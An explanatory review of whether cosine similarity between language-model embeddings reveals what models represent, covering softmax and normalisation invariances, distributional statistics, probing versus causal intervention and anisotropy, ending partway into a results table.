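# Does similarity between contextual embeddings show what a language model represents?

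## Contextual embeddings and the inference drawn from their similarity

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in text. As it processes a text, it computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each word or piece of a word. Researchers often study a model by measuring how similar these vectors are. When two words or sentences have similar vectors, a researcher may conclude that the model represents something they have in common, such as a word sense or who did what to whom. This conclusion can be right, but vectors can also be similar for reasons unrelated to the property being studied.

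### From tokens to contextual embeddings

Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Speech and Language Processing*. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a starting vector for each token in a table and combines it with information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token. BERT, a small Google model from 2018 used in much of the research on embeddings, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

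Context enters through an operation called attention. In a simplified version, the model computes for token i a weighted sum of the vectors x_j of all the tokens it can attend to:

a_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j

The weights α_ij add up to 1, and a token gets a larger weight if its vector has a larger dot product with the vector of token i. (Real models first multiply the vectors by learned matrices, and they run several such sums in parallel.) The layer adds the weighted sum to token i's existing vector, passes the total through a small feedforward network and adds that output too. The starting vector therefore remains part of the total through every layer. Since it depends only on the token and its position, the vectors for two occurrences of a word have something in common at every layer, even if the occurrences differ in meaning.

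A contextual embedding, or hidden state, is the vector for one occurrence of a token in a particular text. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for contextual embeddings with the sentences "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first and the road in the second. BERT attends to words on both sides, so it can compute different vectors for the two occurrences of "it". A left-to-right model, the kind that generates text, attends only to earlier tokens. Because the two sentences are identical up to "too", such a model computes the same vector for "it" in both. The difference in reference can affect its vectors only from the last word onward. The model uses the final layer's vector at each position to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

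A static embedding is a word vector that is the same in every sentence. The best-known methods for producing static embeddings are word2vec, GloVe and fastText, but a transformer's table of starting vectors also contains them. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 starting vectors of RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, into 200 clusters and inspected each by hand. They list 67 clusters as clear cases of shared meaning, including clothing, family relations and body parts. Other clusters held only capitalised words, only adverbs, or only words ending in "-ing". Closeness between starting vectors therefore reflects spelling and grammar as well as meaning, even before the surrounding sentence has influenced them.

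### Measuring closeness

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1 whatever their lengths, vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0, and opposite vectors have a cosine of −1. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with real word counts, in which they describe each word by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near it in Wikipedia. The cosine is 0.996 between "digital" and "information", and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

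Cosine similarity compares one pair of items. Representational similarity analysis compares two systems, such as a model and a group of human raters, using every pair in a set of items. A researcher computes the similarity of each pair in both systems, then correlates the two lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a noun is singular, from a model's vectors.

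### Two ways in which context enters a vector

The idea that closeness between embeddings is related to meaning comes from the linguistics of the 1950s. Joos, Harris and Firth developed the distributional hypothesis that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word, but reads of ongchoi sauteed with garlic, ongchoi over rice and ongchoi leaves with salty sauces, will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts.

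The hypothesis does not specify which kind of similarity a vector captures. "Coffee" and "cup" belong to the same scene but name different kinds of thing. Jurafsky and Martin report a result by Levy and Goldberg in which the kind of similarity depended on the size of the context window. With two words on either side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools, while with five they were words like "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". *Through the Looking Glass* (Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of eye-tracking research, warns against equating cosine similarity with human semantic similarity for this reason. Two vectors may be close because the words name things of the same category, are associated, occur in the same set phrases, or fit the same contexts.

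Contextual embeddings add a further complication because context shapes each vector twice. Ferret (2021), in *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models*, separates the two influences. The training context is the words that surrounded a word throughout the training text, and it affects the word's vector in every occurrence. The local context is the other words in the text being processed, and it affects only the vector for that occurrence. "Disaster" and "catastrophe" might have close vectors because they appeared in similar contexts throughout training, or because a researcher took both from reports about earthquakes.

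Ferret studies the training context by holding the local context fixed. One test sentence begins "Since the 1946 disaster there have been 15 tsunami in the Pacific". Ferret replaced "disaster" with "catastrophe" and then with "misfortune", and compared the vectors at that position. In the first contextual layer of ELMo, a model from just before transformers became standard, the cosine with "disaster" was 0.89 for "catastrophe" and 0.55 for "misfortune". The surrounding words and the position are identical, so neither can explain the difference.

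Across 41,079 sentences, the eighth layer of BERT ranked a synonym first among the candidate words 36.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% for a random ranking. Antonyms also ranked first quite often, as "inaction" did for "action". Opposites appear in much the same contexts, so cosine similarity does not measure sameness of meaning even when the local context is fixed.

### The inference

Set out as an argument, the inference from similarity to representation looks like this:

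1. Items that share property P have closer vectors than items that do not.
2. No other difference between the two groups of items accounts for this.
3. Therefore the model represents P.

P is the target property, the one the researcher wants to know about. Step 1 is a measurement. Step 2 is an assumption unless the experiment's design ensures that it holds, and most problems with the inference come from this step.

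Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) provide a careful example in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*. They studied whether embeddings reflect a sentence's construction, a pattern that some linguists credit with a meaning of its own. For example, "Bob cut Joe the bread" describes a transfer, although the verb "cut" does not. The researchers generated 1,000 sets of 16 sentences, each set combining four verbs with four constructions. They averaged each sentence's token vectors and used an algorithm to sort each set into four clusters by Euclidean distance, though the same reasoning applies to cosines. RoBERTa's clusters matched the constructions more closely than the verbs. The clusters from a much smaller model, trained on only a million tokens, matched the verbs more closely.

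Li and colleagues wrote their templates so that sentences with the same construction had no words in common. This rules out lexical overlap as the cause of the similarity between their vectors. But these sentences still have the same order of word classes and similar lengths, and either could make their vectors similar in a model that encodes nothing about transfer. The researchers then tested the link with meaning separately, using nonsense sentences.

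### Recoverable, prominent, used

Even if step 2 holds, "the model represents P" is ambiguous. It may mean that information about P can be recovered from the vectors, that P accounts for much of how the vectors are arranged overall, or that the model uses P to compute its output.

The chicken sentences show why these claims need different evidence. Let P be what "it" refers to, and consider a left-to-right model's vector at the full stop. The full stop is the same token in both sentences and comes after the word that settles the reference.

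To show that the referent is recoverable, a researcher could train a probe on the full-stop vectors of many such sentences and test it on others. The test sentences would need new nouns and adjectives, because a probe could otherwise succeed by learning that "wide" goes with roads. (Control tasks, which come up later, address the related worry that a probe has merely memorised its labels.)

The referent's prominence is the proportion of the variation among the vectors that is associated with it. The two sentences share ten of their eleven words, so their full-stop vectors are probably very close, and closer to each other than either is to the vector for a sentence about a tired horse. If so, the referent is not prominent, even if a probe can identify it without error. The researcher needs to measure the referent's share of the variation over many sentences.

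To test whether the model uses the information in a vector, the researcher has to intervene. Activation patching means replacing a vector from one run of the model with the vector from another run to see how the output changes. Here the researcher would put the full-stop vector from the "wide" sentence into the "tired" sentence, add a question about what "it" refers to, and see whether the answer changes from the chicken to the road. It may well not change, because later tokens can attend directly to the word "tired" and the model may never use the full-stop vector.

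Closeness best supports the claim that P can be recovered from the embeddings. If an item's nearest neighbours reliably share P with it, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest vector will recover P, at least for items like those tested. In a later draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe a method of this kind for telling word senses apart. It averages the contextual embeddings of the labelled occurrences of each sense, then assigns a new occurrence of "bank" to the sense whose average has the highest cosine with the new embedding. They call it the best-performing algorithm for the task.

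A property can be recoverable from embeddings yet have very little effect on the distances between them. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from a speech model tuned to identify speakers. A probe could recover phonetic information from the model's top layers with some accuracy, but phonetic features contributed almost nothing to a reconstruction of the vectors. A researcher who looked only at similarities would probably have concluded that the phonetic information was gone.

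A feature's prominence in a network's representations also doesn't show how much the network uses it. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to report two features of its input, a simple linear one and a complicated nonlinear one. It reported both perfectly on new data, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one about 5%. This is partly because networks learn simple features earlier, and the gap narrowed when the researchers trained the complicated feature first.

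This imbalance distorted the results of representational similarity analysis. The network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the simple one, and very different from those that computed only the complicated one. Networks that computed only the complicated feature did not even look especially similar to one another. Cosine similarity should be open to the same distortion, because it sums over all coordinates and so gives most weight to whatever varies most. Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with small networks on artificial data, though they report similar biases in transformers.

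A probe's success or failure at recovering information from a model's vectors also does not reliably show whether the model uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer although probes recovered little about the count. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a probe could recover from the vectors of Gemma, an open language model from Google, whether a gain or loss had been realised, including on new prompts. However, pushing the vectors along the corresponding direction did not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

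In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hold that inferring that a model uses the information it represents always requires separate evidence, most commonly from removing or changing the information and observing the downstream effects. They caution that when researchers disable one component of a language model, later components can partly compensate, so a weak effect does not prove that the component was idle. A strong effect shows that the component matters but not what it does.

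This matters for AI safety when researchers want to use a model's internal states to check its output, for instance with probes for truthfulness or unfaithful reasoning. Such a check fails if the measurement depends on something other than what it is meant to measure. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work in which highly accurate probes turned out to rely on the format of the task.

### Rival explanations

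A rival explanation is a cause other than the target property that would produce the same pattern of similarities. For language models the main candidates are these:

- Word form: the items contain the same words, or words with the same spelling.
- Local context: the items come from sentences that resemble each other.
- Next-word similarity: similar words are likely to follow both items, and the model's training objective rewards it for predicting them.
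- Position: the items stand at the same place in their texts, and position is part of the model's input.
- Frequency: how common a word was in training affects its cosines, which tend to understate the similarity that people see between very frequent words.
- Token count: the model splits some words into several tokens, and an average of several vectors may behave differently from a single vector.
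- A few dominant coordinates: the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second coordinates and still have a cosine of 0.98. In real models, a handful of very large coordinates contributes to anisotropy, the tendency of all vectors to point in similar directions.

Contextual embeddings can be similar because the words share a form rather than a meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that pairs sharing a word form had more similar activations than pairs sharing a meaning in all nine models tested (110 million to 70 billion parameters). *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that overlap in surface form can distort the similarity of embeddings.

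An experiment needs a control condition to distinguish a rival cause from the target property, meaning test items in which the rival cause is present and the target property is absent or unchanged, or the reverse. For example, comparing a river bank with a savings bank changes the sense but not the word form, while comparing "couch" with "sofa" changes the form but not the sense. But if the researcher places "couch" and "sofa" in the same sentence, as Ferret's method requires, the identical context can raise the cosine by itself. The result is then hard to interpret unless the researcher also tests an unrelated word in the same slot. Because a control condition for one rival cause can introduce another, researchers also use triangulation, which means checking a conclusion against a different kind of evidence with different likely errors.

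## What training to predict words implies for cosine similarity

Language models are trained to predict the next token, and the training loss does not include cosine similarity. If cosines reflect anything about meaning, they do so indirectly, through what good predictions require of the vectors. Those requirements are loose enough that two models can assign the same probability to every token but differ in which words have similar vectors.

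### What the softmax formula leaves undetermined

In its last step, a model compares the final hidden state h with an output vector w_y for every token y in the vocabulary. (Many papers call output vectors "unembeddings".) The dot product h · w_y is the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | h) = exp(h · w_y) / Σ_k exp(h · w_k)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. For any two tokens y and k, the formula gives

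log p(y | h) − log p(k | h) = h · (w_y − w_k)

The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between scores. Two kinds of change preserve all these differences while altering cosines.

Adding the same vector v to every output vector can change the cosines between them without changing the model's predictions. For a hidden state h, every score changes by the same amount, h · v, which cancels in the softmax. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 220/221, or about 0.995. For the hidden state (2, 1), the scores go from 2 and 1 to 32 and 31, but the first token's probability stays at 0.73.

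The other change rescales the hidden states as well as the output vectors. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every hidden state by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every output vector by 3, the two factors cancel in every dot product, so the predictions stay the same. But the states become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

A stretch can even change which vectors are nearest neighbours. Before stretching, the state (1, 1) has a cosine of 0 with both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After the stretch above, the cosines are 0.8 and −0.8, respectively. Stretching the second coordinate instead swaps the two values. If the first coordinate encoded tense and the second encoded topic, one model's vectors would group sentences by tense and the other's by topic, although both models made the same predictions.

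More generally, a stretch can multiply hidden states by any invertible matrix A and output vectors by the transpose of A's inverse. If two hidden states do not lie on one line through the origin, A can be chosen to give them any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) review a proof of the converse in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* If two models assign the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors have the same number of coordinates and span the whole space, their hidden states differ only by an invertible matrix.

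*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) covers the case in which the vectors do not span the space. For example, if all output vectors have the same third coordinate, the third coordinate of a hidden state has no effect on any probability. Changing the hidden states (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) to (1, 1, 10) and (1, −1, 10) then raises their cosine from 0 to 0.98 without changing any predicted probability.

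Multiplying by A preserves some properties. A linear probe can adjust its weights to compensate for A, so it does equally well on both models. Parallel differences, such as those from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest", stay parallel. Marconato and colleagues give conditions under which a linear property holds either in all models with the same predictions or in none, but cosine similarity has no such guarantee.

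If two models' predictions are only nearly equal, there may be no matrix that maps one model's hidden states to the other's. Nielsen and colleagues prove this with a construction in which hidden states cluster around output vectors. As the output vectors grow longer, each context gives almost all its probability to one token. Rearranging the clusters together with their output vectors then barely affects the predictions, although no matrix turns one arrangement into the other. They also found large differences of this kind between image classifiers that performed about equally well.

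### One model or two

Shifts and stretches relate one model to another. Within a single trained model, the weights are fixed, so every pair of hidden states has one definite cosine. If a researcher finds that items sharing a property have closer vectors, that is a real, nonrandom fact about the model.

The predictions alone can't explain the pattern, because another model could make the same predictions without showing it. Something else must have determined this arrangement, such as the architecture, the random starting weights, the optimiser or a penalty on large weights. A researcher can check how much such choices matter by repeating the measurement on models trained from different random starts.

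### What normalisation layers permit

The formula above places no constraint on the hidden state, but a transformer passes it through normalisation layers. Most current language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that rescaling the whole input does not change the result. Each block of the network therefore receives information only about the hidden state's direction, which is an argument for a measure that ignores length.

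*QuaRot* (2024) restates a theorem that, in a model with RMSNorm, one can rotate all the hidden states passed between blocks and adjust the weights so that the output stays the same, after merging the learned scales into the neighbouring weights. The rotation also leaves the cosines between hidden states unchanged.

Stretching one coordinate of the states generally fails to preserve the scores. For example, tripling the first coordinate turns the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (3, 0) and (0, 1). RMSNorm then rescales both to the same length, which undoes the tripling. If the first coordinates of the output vectors have been divided by 3 to compensate, the first state gets a third of its correct scores, while the second state's scores are unchanged. No fixed set of weights can repair this for every state, because each state may need a different correction.

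The learned scales allow vectors to be stretched after the final normalisation without changing any prediction. For example, the scale for one coordinate can be doubled if that coordinate is halved in every output vector. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing models, relies on this when it merges the last scales into the output matrix. If a model uses one table for both starting vectors and output vectors, it needs two separate tables after the change. Cosines in the last layer can therefore depend on whether the researcher reads the vectors before or after the learned scales are applied.

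BERT and GPT-2 use an older method, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of a vector's own coordinates. This gives the direction (1, 1, …, 1) a special role, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so arbitrary rotations are possible only after the network is rewritten in RMSNorm form. If the learned scales stay in place, even fewer changes are possible. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports that GPT-2's coordinates can be reordered, but their signs cannot be changed independently. Neither reordering coordinates nor changing their signs would affect cosines.

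Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, one change to the model can alter cosines without altering predictions. Suppose someone adds 10 to every coordinate of every vector in GPT-2's token table. Each LayerNorm removes the addition before a block processes the state. GPT-2 also uses this table for its output vectors, where the addition changes every token's logit by the same amount and so leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But the added 10s remain in the hidden states between blocks. Two states (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2), with a cosine of 0, would become (11, 9, 10) and (11, 11, 8), with a cosine of 0.987. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by subtracting each vector's mean before computing cosines.

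Comparisons between trained models suggest that their hidden states are somewhat similar, but less so than their predictions. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared ten models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. Picozzi gave each model the same contexts and ranked every pair of contexts by distance. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for distances between predicted distributions and 0.62 for distances between middle-layer vectors. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that two states should count as close when they produce similar distributions. That measure depends only on the probabilities, so stretching the space of hidden states without changing the predictions does not affect it.

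### Centring output vectors and fixing their length

Nielsen's March 2026 working paper, *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, examines the output vectors of softmax classifiers, which include language models. For any two different output vectors a and b, adding the same vector to all output vectors can make the cosine between a and b exactly −1 or exactly 1, depending on the vector added, without changing any probability. Subtracting the midpoint of a and b leaves the two pointing in opposite directions. Adding −a + (b − a)/2 instead turns them into (b − a)/2 and 3(b − a)/2, which point the same way.

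Centring, which means subtracting the average of all output vectors from each one, fixes this. Any shift moves the average by the same amount as the vectors, so the centred vectors and their cosines are the same for every shifted version of the model.

Even centred cosines do not show which tokens are likely in the same contexts. In one of Nielsen's examples, five tokens have the centred output vectors (1.4, −1), (1.4, 1), (−0.9, 0.3), (−1, 0) and (−0.9, −0.3). The third and fifth tokens have a cosine of 0.8, yet they can never tie for the highest probability. Their scores are equal only when the hidden state's second coordinate is 0, and then another token always scores higher. If the first coordinate is negative, the fourth token scores highest, because its vector lies between theirs. The second and third tokens have a cosine of about −0.6, but they tie for the highest probability at the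 hidden state (−0.7, 2.3).

Even if all output vectors have length 1, a third token's vector can lie between two similar ones and make that token more probable than both wherever those two are equally probable. Nielsen constructs six centred vectors of length 1 in which two tokens whose vectors have a cosine of 0.8 can never tie as the most probable, while two with a cosine of −0.8 can.

When lengths are fixed, a cosine very close to 1 between two tokens' output vectors limits the ratio between the tokens' probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio is h · (w_y − w_k), where h is the hidden state and w_y and w_k are the output vectors. It cannot exceed the length of h times the distance between the output vectors. With output vectors of length 1 and a hidden state of length 10, a cosine of 0.999 means that one token is at most about 1.6 times as probable as the other. At a cosine of 0.8, the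 ratio can exceed 500.

These results concern output vectors. As Nielsen points out, adding the same vector v to every hidden state does change a softmax classifier's probabilities, because the extra score v · w_y differs from token to token. A model with an adjustable bias for each token could compensate for this. For hidden states, the main concern is the stretch.

### How regularisation selects a scale

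The best-known warning about cosine similarity, *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024), comes from research on recommender systems. It studies models fitted to a table X that records which users consumed which items. These models approximate X by the product XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are user vectors and the rows of B are item vectors. A predicted score is the dot product of a user vector and an item vector, so the stretch applies here too.

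Whether the stretch matters depends on the regularisation, a penalty that training adds to discourage large values. When the penalty applies to the product ABᵀ, a stretch changes neither the fit nor the penalty, so training has many equally good solutions with different cosines. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, reasonable rescalings of a single solution produced very different item similarities.

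When separate penalties apply to the user vectors and the item vectors, the cosines are unique. Suppose the squares of one coordinate sum to 16 over the users and to 1 over the items, for a total penalty of 17. Halving the coordinate for users and doubling it for items reduces the total to 4 + 4 = 8, the lowest that any such rescaling can reach. Training therefore determines the scale. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this scale is the best one for measuring semantic similarity.

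The result carries over to transformers only in part. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of individual weights, which resembles the separate penalties. Normalisation layers also limit how far coordinates can be stretched. So the finding that cosines can be completely arbitrary does not apply directly. Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or worse problems because their layers may be regularised differently, but they analysed and tested only linear models. Still, they seem right that training choices unrelated to meaning can affect the scale of each coordinate, and therefore the cosine.

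*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) cites research suggesting that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, often produces vectors whose ordinary angles and distances are informative, even though the training objective does not require this. The reliability of a given model's cosine similarities therefore has to be measured.

### Why similar continuations produce similar vectors

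Although the predictions do not fix the cosines, they do constrain them. Suppose the model reads a context with final hidden state h, and the next token is y. To increase the probability of y, training pushes h in the direction

w_y − Σ_k p(k | h) w_k

Training pushes the hidden state in the direction of the correct token's output vector minus the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. When the same tokens tend to follow two contexts, their hidden states receive similar pushes and move towards each other.

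If two contexts have identical next-token probabilities, their hidden states have the same dot product with every difference w_y − w_k. When these differences span the space, the hidden states must be identical. A stretch cannot separate them, because it applies the same matrix to both. The uncertainty about cosines therefore concerns contexts whose next-token probabilities differ, whether slightly or greatly. This argument applies only to the final vector, just before the softmax. In earlier layers, the two contexts may still have quite different vectors.

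*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) tested the connection on small transformers with 4 to 12 layers, trained on artificial data and simple children's stories. The pattern of which words follow which contexts predicted the cosines between the trained vectors well.

Similar next-word predictions are therefore a rival explanation for high cosine similarity. For example, "The capital of France is" and "Helen of Troy ran away with" can both continue with "Paris". If their final vectors are close, the shared next word is enough to explain it, even if the model represents no similarity between the city and the Trojan prince.

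### Toy languages without shared continuations

Most long contexts occur only once in a training corpus, so each has exactly one observed continuation. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out that language models still learn similarities between contexts, which is puzzling given a theory called neural collapse. The theory predicts that when each context has a single correct next word and those words are equally common, long training will place the contexts for different words equally far apart. Contexts followed by "car" would be no closer to contexts followed by "truck" than to contexts followed by "dog".

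The researchers trained small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input consists of an identification number, a colour word such as "dark red" and a shape word such as "small circle". The correct output is one of eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE. RED_SQUARE is a separate token, and nothing in the output marks it as related to RED_CIRCLE. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis to test whether the similarity between the last layer's vectors depends on how many attributes two inputs share or only on whether they have the same label.

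Early in training, the vectors followed the shared attributes, and for some models the correlation was close to 1. With further training, the correlation declined and the vectors moved towards separating the eight labels equally. Larger models showed both stages more strongly, so the early structure did not result from the models being too small to separate the labels.

The other two languages are closer to real grammar. In one, the classes of the subject and the verb together determine the class of the object. In the other, the position of words in a nested structure determines which earlier word controls the last one. Both showed the same rise and decline, but in the nested language the structure peaked later and the narrowest models kept more of it.

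The early structure probably arises because individual words recur even when whole contexts do not. "Dark red" and "light red" each occur before RED_CIRCLE, RED_SQUARE and the other red labels, so training pushes their vectors in similar directions. Zhao and colleagues obtained the same rise and decline in a much simpler model that adds word vectors and normalises the sum. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the simpler model's first training step favours the shared attributes.

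In the late stage, a model can represent a feature even if inputs that share it don't have more similar vectors. A fully trained model still has to identify colour and shape to choose the right label. If the eight groups of vectors are equally far apart, a linear probe can separate the four red groups from the four blue ones, because a flat boundary can divide equidistant points in any way. The probe would then recover colour perfectly, but two red inputs with different shapes would be no closer than a red one and a blue one, so cosine similarity would miss the shared colour.

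These models were trained on the same few hundred or few thousand examples up to 10,000 times, whereas large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. The experiments also used one prediction per example, while training a large language model includes predictions from very short contexts, which often recur with different continuations. Large models may therefore never reach the late stage. Zhao and colleagues also found that structure based on attributes could remain visible in earlier layers while the labels dominated near the output, so the choice of layer matters too.

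### Predicting vectors from corpus statistics

If word statistics shape the vectors, we should be able to predict similarities from the text alone. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, derive how training changes a token's starting vector and find that the distribution of the tokens that follow the token is a main influence. The distribution of the tokens that precede it is likewise a main influence on its output vector.

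They used addition problems to test which statistics matter. Each input contained a number from 101 to 140 and two small numbers from 11 to 20, and the model had to give the sum. In the basic version, the small numbers differed in which answers they led to, and their vectors quickly became ordered, with 11 closer to 12 than to 20. In a second version, every small number led to the same range of answers but occurred with different large numbers. The order still appeared, but more slowly.

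A third version used modular addition, in which the answers wrap around like hours on a clock. All the small numbers had the same distribution of answers and of accompanying numbers. A linear model gave them vectors pointing in nearly the same direction and failed to learn the task. A nonlinear network learned it and recovered the order, apparently by using which inputs went with which answers. So even a cosine near 1 between two numbers' vectors may mean only that the simple statistics do not distinguish those numbers.

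Yao and Xu also trained models with the architecture of Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba, on parts of a large text collection. The cosine between two tokens' starting vectors correlated with the cosine between their next-token distributions, and the match was best for the most similar pairs. The derivation leaves out attention, so it explains the starting vectors but not how context later changes them.

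Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain more elaborate patterns. In many models, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle. The researchers start from a measure of how much more often two words i and j occur near each other than chance would predict:

M_ij ≈ log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

P_ij is the probability of finding the two words together, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. In Wikipedia, this quantity for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers prove that word vectors fitted to such statistics have coordinates that rise and fall like waves over the year. The largest pair of coordinates is proportional to cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12) for month t, so the months form a circle when plotted on these two coordinates. The coordinates that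 follow faster waves are smaller.

The predicted circle appeared both in static embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. The theory predicts an open curve for calendar years, which don't repeat in a cycle, and both kinds of vector formed one.

The circle also survived when the researchers replaced all the month–month statistics with chance values. Other words contain the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". The months' vectors thus depend on seasonal vocabulary as a whole.

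Karkada and colleagues note that when an algorithm learns separate vectors for words and for their contexts, the statistics determine the word vectors only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix, so here too the vectors can be stretched. The researchers obtain a definite geometry by assuming a particular random start, in which the two sets of vectors are balanced, and following the training from there.

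### Can distributional structure carry meaning?

The words "January" and "February" occur in similar texts because the months are neighbours, and people write about the same weather, holidays and sports in both. So even if their vectors are close only because of these shared contexts, as a sceptic might say, that closeness still reflects a fact about the calendar. This suggests that the distributional and semantic explanations need not be rivals, because a similarity can arise from word statistics and still correspond to meaning.

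This reply is persuasive for the months, since their real order can be recovered from the vectors. Karkada and colleagues add that language models have been found to use such circular structure to answer questions like which month comes five months after November. But the presence of the circle does not show that a model uses it, because the circle also appears in static word vectors built from co-occurrence counts, which do not answer questions.

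Some statistical regularities do not correspond to the property a researcher is studying. Gemma 2 2B splits years into separate digits, and Karkada and colleagues found that 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar vectors because they share their last digits. For the names of US states, the strongest pattern in the vectors separated two-token names, such as "New York" and "West Virginia", from the rest. The researchers left that pattern out when they compared the vectors with a map.

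The distributional and semantic explanations can therefore be tested against each other when they predict different similarities. Both predict that "January" and "February" will be similar, because the two months are close both in the calendar and in the texts that mention them. Years provide a better test. If the vectors encode only historical time, 1835 should be closer to 1836 than to 1935, whereas shared final digits would tend to make it closer to 1935. Antonyms provide another test because they share contexts but not meanings.

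## Measurements of the embedding space: common directions, word frequency and token counts

A cosine of 0.8 between two words is hard to interpret without knowing the cosine between unrelated words in the same model. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) notes that unrelated texts get a large positive cosine in trained models, and that its level depends on the model. If a model's vectors instead pointed evenly in all directions, two unrelated vectors of 768 numbers would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0.

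### Self-similarity and the random-word baseline

The first well-known survey of this kind was Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* It covered ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a left-to-right model that OpenAI released in 2019. Ethayarajh took sentences from public test sets in which the same words recur in different contexts, and computed each word's self-similarity, the average cosine between its occurrences:

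SelfSim(w) = 1/(n² − n) · Σ_j Σ_{k≠j} cos(h_j, h_k)

Here n is the number of contexts and h_j is the vector of word w in context j. A static embedding would score 1. In all three models, self-similarity fell towards the upper layers. Words like "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest scores, although they have few senses. A low score therefore seems to reflect the variety of a word's contexts more than the number of its senses.

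Ethayarajh measured anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen words. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last. If two random words average 0.99, even a self-similarity score of 0.95 means that the occurrences of a single word are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-word average from the scores for that layer.

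Subtracting the baseline shows whether a cosine is high for its layer, but it lowers every pair's score in that layer by the same amount, so the ranking of pairs stays the same. It also forces every score to be low when the baseline is close to 1. With a baseline of 0.99, even a word whose vector never changes scores only 0.01. Ethayarajh concluded from scores near 0 that GPT-2's last layer was almost maximally context-specific, but the baseline there was so high that no word could have scored much above 0.

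### A few coordinates can determine the cosine

A single large coordinate can produce a high baseline. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a dot product of 10,000, and each has a squared length of 10,001, so their cosine is 0.9999. If the first coordinate is about 100 for every word in the model, it does not distinguish words from each other. Subtracting 100 from that coordinate in both vectors leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

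Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that real models come close to this. The cosine of u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, u_i v_i / (|u| |v|), so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia to find which coordinates contributed most. They then removed the top three coordinates, recomputed the cosines and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. The table gives their results for one late layer of each transformer (XLNet is another model from 2019) and for two sets of static embeddings.

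| Model | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
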